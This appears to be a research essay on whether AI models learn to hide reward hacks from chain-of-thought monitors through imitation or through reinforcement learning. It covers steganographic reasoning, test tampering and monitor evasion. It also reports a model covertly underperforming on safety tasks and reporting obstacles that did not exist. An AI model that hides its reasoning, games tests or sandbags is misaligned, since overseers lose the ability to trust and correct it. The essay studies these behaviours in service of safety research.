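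The researchers reduced this behaviour by penalising detected tampering during reinforcement learning. Hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell below 20%, and its honest performance kept improving. As they raised the penalty, its hacking rate on HumanEval also fell, from 38% to 15%. Comparing the files is enough to detect tampering in this environment, so the penalty gave the model no reason to change its reasoning.

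### Why the two routes overlap

The final hacks in Countdown-Code fit the usual description of behaviour learned from reward, because the model sampled them itself and training reinforced them. But most of the affected models sampled them often enough only because they had earlier copied a few from o4-mini. The MBPP models were also fine-tuned on hacks, so it is similarly hard to separate what they learned from examples from what they learned from reward.

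Developers can rarely avoid this overlap by skipping imitation. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning hardly converged without earlier supervised fine-tuning, because the base model followed the task instructions so poorly that nearly everything it produced scored badly. Fine-tuning gave it reasonable responses for the reward to choose between. Whether a model discovered a behavior through reward therefore always depends on the checkpoint it started from, and anyone who claims that concealment emerged from reward needs to describe the reasoning the model had already copied.

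Countdown-Code does not show whether models can also learn concealment by imitating examples. Its hacks are overt, and in the published example the model writes in its reasoning that it will override the test. An experiment could test this by replacing the 190 hacking traces with versions whose reasoning disguises the hack, then running the same reinforcement learning without a monitor. If the resulting hacks were harder to detect than those from the original traces, imitation would have introduced the concealment as well as the hacking.

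### When imitation succeeds and reward fails

Some kinds of concealment are much easier to copy than to discover. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares three abilities: hiding a given message in innocuous text (steganography), reasoning in an unreadable format that isn't meant to look innocuous, and working through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else (steganographic reasoning).

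The researchers told or trained the models to do each of these, so that they could measure ability separately from any tendency to use it. They also switched off the chain of thought and had the models work in their visible output. A language model rated how suspicious that output looked.

Schulz and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, for reinforcement learning. The reward rose with the share of hidden values that could be recovered from the text and fell as suspicion increased. The model learned to hide messages almost perfectly in about 100 steps. For hidden reasoning, it recovered only 69% of the values after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first value right but was near chance from the third onwards. They think that in such cases the model computes the first few values internally and then only hides the results.

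Fine-tuning on correct examples did better. The experiments covered 11 combinations of six models, with 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, and two versions of the task. In six combinations, the model reached 95% accuracy at hidden reasoning, but needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as it did to learn to hide a message. In the other five, it did not reach 95% within the training budget.

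| Method | Hiding a message | Reasoning inside innocuous text |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Several models succeeded | Essentially none did |
| Reinforcement learning | Learned in about 100 steps | 69% accuracy after 760 steps |
| Fine-tuning | Learned in 300 to 2,100 steps | Learned in 6 of 11 combinations, after 900 to 10,200 steps |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took 10,200 fine-tuning steps on a problem with nine values and three possible states for each. Reinforcement learning had failed on a simpler problem, with five values and two possible states for each. Steps of the two methods aren't equivalent, so a much longer reinforcement learning run might still have succeeded.

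The exception was a cover task chosen because it makes hiding information especially easy. On that task, models learned hidden reasoning by every method, and reinforcement learning took only about 20 steps when each correct hidden value earned credit. When only the final answer earned reward, the same model did no better than chance, although a larger one succeeded.

Schulz and colleagues treat fine-tuning as an upper limit on what a model can be brought to do, because the model does not have to find the behaviour first. If a model learns a behaviour by imitation, some setting of its parameters produces that behaviour. Reinforcement learning also needs a series of smaller changes leading to the behaviour, each of which the model already samples sometimes and raises the reward.

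An outcome-only reward can fail to teach a hidden computation that the model rarely performs. Suppose a model does the computation correctly in one response out of 10,000 and guesses a yes-or-no answer in the rest. About 5,000 of the guesses will be right, so nearly all the reinforcement goes to guessing rather than to the one response that did the computation.

If a model can't learn a behaviour by imitating thousands of correct examples, it is unlikely to learn it from reward in a comparable amount of training. But success at imitation doesn't establish whether the model would also learn the behaviour from reward.

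The gap between learning concealment from examples and learning it from reward is probably much smaller for the hacks in the small-model experiments, because a model that hardcodes a test only has to leave the hack out of its reasoning. The results of Schulz and colleagues are therefore reassuring about models that would need to hide long reasoning, but they provide little evidence about hacks that need almost no reasoning.

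Researchers could try to estimate this distance before training. EleutherAI's *Reward hacking indicators* describes a way to do this for hacking, which is to start the model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit likely, then correct for how improbable that text was. Text from a fine-tuned copy of the model worked better than text from unrelated or prompted models, because it led to more exploits and the original model gave it a higher probability. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend perfectly separated the exploits that later emerged from those that did not. EleutherAI cautions that the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning runs. The same method could show whether a model is close to producing the disguised reasoning that researchers want it to imitate.

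### Whether the hidden reasoning does any work

Schulz and colleagues also tested whether successful models relied on the values they had hidden. They changed one hidden value partway through and let the model continue. A model that had computed everything internally should have returned to the correct values. No successful model did so beyond the first three or four values. Some carried the error forward, including the models trained by reinforcement learning on the convenient task and two of the fine-tuned ones. Two other fine-tuned models produced values that matched neither the true sequence nor the altered one.

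Imitation can therefore teach a model reasoning that it depends on, if the copied text contains the steps it needs. Disguised reasoning written before a hardcoded answer contains no such steps. What the traces contain may matter as much as whether the model learns from examples or from reward, so a fair comparison has to separate the two effects.

### Prompted and planted hacks

Many tests of monitors don't train a model at all, either on examples or with reward. A researcher can instead prompt a model to hack or edit a hack into a transcript. It would be a mistake to treat these results as evidence about models trained by imitation, let alone about models trained against a monitor.

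*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) shows why researchers use planted hacks anyway. It introduces a benchmark that tests monitors on transcripts of AI agents doing machine learning research. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and their hacks covered only a few types. The benchmark therefore combines 41 transcripts with natural hacks and 128 with planted ones. Planting a hack also gives exact labels, which are useful when the median transcript has 264 commands and only one is a hack.

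However, these hacks were not selected by training against a monitor. Finding them shows that a monitor can search a long transcript, but the hacks that remain after a penalty are the ones a monitor tends to miss. *hacktrace* (2026), which trains detectors on labelled behaviour from a coding model, describes a feedback loop in which using a monitor in training changes the behaviour it has to detect. It also cites work that casts doubt on whether probes fitted to other models' data keep working as an agent changes.

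### Equal behaviour with different internals

The closest evidence on this comparison comes from model organisms with harmless quirks. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 1 billion parameters to hold false beliefs about baking, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed it about equally often. Most models' rates ended within 6 percentage points of a reference model's.

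They then tried to identify each quirk from the models' activations. Success varied widely between training methods, even among models with matched behaviour, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. Retraining one set of models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

Quirks were particularly hard to detect in student models, which learned them by imitating another trained model, the teacher. One tool, a language model trained to interpret activations, identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases for students, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. For students of teachers trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students learn the quirk from a teacher's ordinary-sounding output, and so don't pick up the stylistic oddities of specially written training data.

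Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, add that imitation can change much more than the intended behaviour. They examined 80 released models fine-tuned to follow a hidden decision rule, and asked a judge to tell the models' mathematical reasoning from the base model's. On a score based on the judge's results, where 100% means indistinguishable, the fine-tuned models averaged 46.7%. Retraining with DPO on the same rules significantly improved this score.

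The original models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", which may explain part of the damage. A probe fitted on such a model could detect the side effects of fine-tuning instead of the hidden behaviour. It would then appear to work on that model but fail on one without those side effects.

A copy could make a detector look either better or worse than it is, so researchers also can't assume that it is simply an easier test. In 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, Wang and colleagues found that one simple method for reading activations worked better when a model had stayed closer to its base. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks built into the normal post-training process, which is supposedly more realistic, were often harder to identify. The two results concern different tools and different ideas of realism.

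None of the seven methods was reinforcement learning, and Szablewski and colleagues expect that it may leave a different kind of trace.

### A comparison that would settle the question

No published study appears to have trained one model by both routes to the same hacking rate and monitor recall. Such a study would begin with a single checkpoint that had never seen examples of hacking. It would need one task with a simple hack, such as hardcoding, and another where the model has to write out its reasoning to find the exploit. From that checkpoint, researchers would train several groups of models:

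| Group | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered | Task reward and monitor penalty, with no hints or examples | Provides concealment learned from reward |
| Outside copies | Fine-tuning on disguised reasoning by another model | Represents the usual stand-in |
| Matched copies | Fine-tuning on responses sampled from a discovered model | Changes the training signal but keeps the text |
| Open hackers | Task reward alone, and fine-tuning on open hacks | Separates concealment from hacking |
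| Honest models | True reward, and fine-tuning on honest solutions | Shows the side effects of each kind of training |

The matched copies are the most important addition. If discovered models differ from outside copies, the cause could be the training signal or the style of the text. Matched copies learn from text that the discovered models write, so any remaining difference must come from how the models learned.

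Szablewski and colleagues deliberately gave students a different base model from their teachers, because a student with the same base can pick up traits that are not visible in the teacher's text. Matched copies would carry this risk, since they would share a base with the discovered models. To check for it, researchers could fine-tune another copy on only the honest responses of a discovered model. If that copy began to hack, it would have learned something from the text that a reader can't see.

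The discovered models and both kinds of copy should match in hacking rate, recall, false positive rate and honest solve rate on new problems. Researchers could adjust the amount of fine-tuning to achieve this. They could also average a trained model's parameters with those of the starting checkpoint, a method that Wang and colleagues use to make model organisms more natural:

merged parameters = (1 − q) · starting parameters + q · trained parameters

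A lower q weakens the learned behaviour. But merging has its own effects on the model, so it would be safer to apply merging to every group or to none. Matching recall also requires many hacks, since measuring a recall of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 384.

Reinforcement learning runs vary so much that each group should have about ten seeds. Some runs with the penalty will probably end in honest work or open hacking, and researchers would have to leave these out of the comparison. That is acceptable when comparing finished models, as long as they report how many runs they dropped. At the $100 per run that Anwar and colleagues estimated, ten runs for each of the three kinds of reward would cost about $3,000 in total.

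The two views of imitation then predict different results:

| Test | If the route makes no difference | If the route matters |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors not used in training | Equal recall on discovered models and outside copies | Higher recall on discovered models, whose concealment fits the training monitor |
| New tasks with different flaws | Equal rates of hidden hacking | Different rates, even for matched copies |
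| Altering the reasoning before the answer | Answers change equally often | On tasks that need written reasoning, answers change more often in discovered models |
| Probes fitted on copies, then applied to discovered models | As accurate as probes fitted on other discovered models | Clearly less accurate |
| Further training without the penalty | Concealment fades at the same rate | It fades at different rates |

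Text monitors cannot tell discovered models from matched copies on the original tasks, because a good copy writes the same kind of text. Any differences would have to appear on new tasks, in the activations, after changes to the reasoning, or during further training. The probe test should include both honest answers and hacks from the same model.

If matched copies behave like discovered models but outside copies do not, the difference comes from the text used to train the copies. Researchers could then train one model under reward and publish its responses, so that others could make realistic copies with little compute. If matched copies also differ from discovered models, a detector tested only on imitation-trained models would need to be tested on models trained under reward before anyone relied on it.

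## How far small-model results carry to larger models

The comparison of discovered and copied concealment would use small models, but developers mainly need to know about much larger ones. The incentive is the part of the argument most likely to carry over, because a monitor penalty gives concealed hacks the same advantage over open ones at any model size.

How a model responds to that incentive may depend on its size. A larger model may sample concealed hacks more or less often, and it may need its written reasoning less to carry them out. The monitor also matters. Anwar and colleagues paired 7-billion-parameter models with monitors of about the same size, which read only the prompt and the reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes monitoring full trajectories, including the model's actions. A monitor that also sees actions might catch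 hacks that a monitor limited to the prompt and reasoning would miss.

### When hacking never starts

EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. Some exploits were trivial and others were hard for the best open coding models of the time, but the problem descriptions contained clues that a model could in principle use to work out the flaw. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many ways, including giving them feedback on a first attempt and changing the mix of exploits. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In the published run, the gap between the scores from the flawed and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

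The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS-20b still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen models' weaker tendency to use exploits unprompted also explains the slow reinforcement learning, but it had not yet trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning to check.

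Neither Qwen 3 nor GPT-OSS behaves the same way in every study. EleutherAI found Qwen3-4B too weak to study further, yet it learned to hack in every unmonitored run that Wong and colleagues observed on LeetCode problems. Their environment has the same flaw in every problem, so a hack that works once works on all of them. EleutherAI's has 26 kinds of exploit, so training has fewer chances to reinforce each one. The GPT-OSS models, which generalised readily from examples, did not learn to hack after the UK AI Security Institute trained them on documents about their training environment's flaws.

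A run in which hacking never takes off cannot test whether a monitor penalty leads to concealment. Suppose a model hacks in 0.5% of 50,000 training answers, and the monitor misses 10% of the hacks. The whole run then contains only 25 concealed hacks for reward to reinforce. If the model hacked in 80% of its answers, there would be 4,000. The meaning of a failed reproduction therefore depends on the control run:

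| Without the penalty | With the penalty | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Little hacking | Little hacking | Hacking never began, so the run did not test concealment |
| Mostly open hacking | Little hacking | The penalty reduced hacking in this run |
| Mostly open hacking | Mostly open hacking | The penalty was too weak, or training too short, to favour concealment |
| Mostly open hacking | Mostly hidden hacking | The effect reproduced |

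If an 8-billion-parameter model never finds the exploit, that is little reassurance about a more capable model, which may find it early.

### Experiments with 1 billion parameters

Some rare hacks may become common with longer training alone. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts. A hidden part of the reward went to any text containing an arbitrary word that the prompt never mentioned. In one experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the rewarded word varied between runs. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 48% by step 100, when training stopped.

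Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. This is right in principle, because training can reinforce anything the model sometimes samples. However, the three lowest starting rates are very imprecise, since they match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples. In practice, the length of a run also limits which behaviours can be reinforced. These runs lasted 100 steps of 128 responses each, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would probably never have appeared.

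Hacking also spread faster when the task was harder. When a text earned the visible reward only by satisfying every writing constraint, which the model almost never managed, the hidden word appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. When the model got partial credit for each of seven constraints, this took 77 steps. This fits the LeetCode results, where easier problems reduced hacking. It also complicates comparisons between model sizes, because the same problem may be nearly impossible for one model and routine for another. A better comparison would use problems that each model solves honestly at about the same rate.

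Prime Intellect argues that small models are the right place to study reward hacking because one experiment cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes, and a researcher can run dozens of variants in a day. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a hosted training service, and it uses the same post to offer free credits and prizes for experiments run on that service.

Not all of the paper's own results carried over even from 1 billion parameters to 3 billion. In the smaller model, a prompt that allowed it to optimise for any scoring pattern made hacking start at step 51 instead of step 64. The larger model started hacking at step 66 without that prompt, but did not hack within 100 steps with it. These appear to be single runs, so the difference could be chance. The experiments are evidence about how reward amplifies a rare behaviour, but not about how a model comes to conceal one,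 because they had no CoT monitor and the hack was adding a word, which needs no reasoning.

### A larger model that succeeded where a smaller one failed

Schulz and colleagues compared two model sizes directly, though they studied hidden reasoning rather than reward hacking. The models had to track a yes-or-no value through nine changes while writing an answer to an unrelated problem. This cover task makes hiding information especially easy, and the prompt included instructions for hiding it. The models were rewarded for getting the final value right, with a small bonus for correct formatting and a deduction if a monitor flagged the text as suspicious.

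After 40 training steps of 64 responses each, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 54% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. Its hidden intermediate values also became fully accurate, although the reward did not depend on them.

The smaller model succeeded when it received credit for each hidden value, so it was capable of the task. It failed only when it had to discover the method from a reward for the final result, which is closer to how developers normally train models. A larger model probably gets the whole computation right more often before training, which gives the reward more correct attempts to reinforce. If so, experiments on small models may understate what large models can learn from reward.

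This evidence is limited to one task and one pair of models, and Schulz and colleagues apparently trained each model only once with this reward. The two models come from different generations of the Qwen family, so they differ in more than size. The smaller one might also have succeeded after more than 40 steps. The larger model wasn't very good at looking innocuous either. Schulz and colleagues count text as covert only if it scores 3 or below on a suspicion scale from 1 to 10. The larger model's text averaged 5.2 and was still at about 4 near the end of training, though the score was still falling when training stopped.

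The other experiments don't settle whether small-model results carry to larger models. When nine models were given examples in the prompt instead of being trained, only the strongest, GPT-5.5, succeeded on the same cover task, which suggests that capability helps. But when models were fine-tuned on a harder cover task, the largest one, Inkling, was still near chance after 2,000 steps. A smaller version of Inkling needed 3,000 steps to learn that task, so the larger model's run was too short to show whether it could learn it too.

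### Hacks that take real reasoning

On the other hand, small coding tasks could make concealment look easier than it is. Hardcoding a test takes almost no written reasoning, but a harder exploit may require the model to write out steps that a monitor can read. Schulz and colleagues are therefore less concerned about unfaithful reasoning on tasks that require many tokens of reasoning.

There is some evidence that reasoning is harder to manipulate on such tasks. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a March 2026 study of whether models can follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Success ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 models. Among open-weight models, larger ones did better. But success fell on harder tasks and with longer reasoning, and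 reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced it more than tenfold. Many of the small models in the hacking experiments are instruction-tuned models without long training as reasoners, so their reasoning may be easier to change than that of a large reasoning model.

The study tested whether models can deliberately follow an instruction, though, whereas a monitor penalty can reinforce omissions that began by accident. Its most reassuring figures are also out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra changed its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

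### Falling monitorability at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often.

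OpenAI says in the model's system card that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside apparently unrelated text. It takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which would support the view that simple hacks are the easiest to hide. But it is hard to know in advance which tasks need less reasoning. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks involved no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings.

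OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from tests that told the model to evade. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card as also reporting lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions with no incentive to evade.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, describes another problem that OpenAI researchers noticed without trying to elicit it, and quotes OpenAI's account. When Astra worked on safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist. In a follow-up test with otherwise matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was framed as safety research and 16% when framed as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions, the reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did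 not flag it as misalignment. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic, and suggested that the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

None of this confirms the small-model experiments, which compared otherwise similar runs with and without a monitor penalty. Nobody has published such a comparison for Astra, and OpenAI's practice is not to show chains of thought to the automated graders used in reinforcement learning, apart from the accidental lapses that Redwood Research reviewed.

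Several other causes are plausible, including a change in architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This could let a model do more work between written words. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

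Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, describes a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, which linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater capability. According to the outlet, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests. It also reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a shorter one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so the choice to save computing power may explain part of the loss of transparency.

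The trend has continued since September. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model evades CoT monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

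To find out whether a monitor penalty has the same effect on frontier models, a company would have to train copies of one model on the same flawed task, with and without the penalty. Outsiders cannot do this. Schulz and colleagues could not afford larger reinforcement learning runs on frontier models even for their narrower question, and they say they would welcome safety teams at leading companies applying this kind of pressure to their own models.
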